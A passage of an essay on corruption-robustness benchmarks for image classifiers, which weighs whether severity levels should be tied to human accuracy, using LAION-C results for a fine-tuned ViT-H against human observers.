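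| Accuracy with defocus blur | 92% | 84% | 55% | 30% | 17% |

If real curves looked like this, level 5 blur would be much harder for people than level 5 noise, and a reader could instead compare level 5 noise with blur between levels 3 and 4. All existing scores would remain valid. But the levels would still be uneven, and a corruption that was easy for people at all five levels would remain so, which makes this approach better suited to an established benchmark than to a new one.

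The value of measuring human accuracy also depends on what the scores are for. If a researcher only wants to know whether a new training method beats an old one on the same corruptions, any levels that separate the two will do, and human accuracy adds little. Human accuracy becomes important when somebody claims that a network is as robust as a person, or that level 5 is too severe to count.

### Whether human limits are the right yardstick

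A more basic objection is that there is no special reason to base severity levels on human vision. If a network can recognise objects where people see only speckle, a benchmark that stops at the human limit won't measure that ability. It may also treat a network's failures as acceptable on images that still contain plenty of information.

LAION-C provides good evidence for this. Li and colleagues tested whether its images were solvable at all by further training ViT-H, a large vision transformer, on 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. On the strongest level of Vertical Lines, a distortion that redraws the photograph as short coloured strokes, the model's accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Its average over the five levels rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, far above the best observer's 55.3%. The images clearly still contained the information needed to name the object, although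 people couldn't make full use of it.

The result is less clear for other distortions. Training raised accuracy from 14.7 to 47.7% on the strongest Mosaic level, but only from 8.1 to 14.3% on the strongest Stickers level, where patches hide about 92% of the object. (The Stickers figures are doubtful, because accuracy before training averages 45% across the five levels, while the paper's summary gives 25%.) So the designer can't tell from human accuracy alone whether a level at which people fail will be easy for a trained network or close to impossible.

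The comparison was also unequal. The network was trained on hundreds of thousands of distorted images, while the observers had a ten-minute warm-up in which Li and colleagues used other distortions, so that nobody could adapt in advance. People who spent a week looking at Vertical Lines might improve a good deal too. A human threshold measured this way is the limit of an unpractised person, so it is a fair comparison only for a network that has not been trained on the distortions.

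The best reply to the objection is that an image's label depends on what people can see in it. A clean photograph is labelled "dog" because people who look at it see a dog. After heavy corruption the label stays the same, but people may no longer be able to see a dog in the picture. A network that still answers correctly may be relying on the background, such as a patch of lawn, which Li and colleagues think is likely for the heavily covered images. Whether that counts as recognising the dog is debatable. As long as most people can still name the object in the corrupted image, the label is justified, and a network that gets it wrong has clearly made a mistake.

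The reply doesn't cover cases where the right answer can be known without people recognizing it in the damaged picture. The designer of a corrupted image knows what was in the clean original, just as a doctor can check a blurry X-ray against a later biopsy. In such cases, it would be wasteful to discard a network that can identify what people can't. A benchmark for these uses could go beyond the 15% level and take its labels from the clean originals. It should report those levels separately and use a network trained on the same corruption to show how much information is left, because below about 10% human accuracy, observers in a 16-way task are nearly all guessing and their answers no longer distinguish one level from the next.
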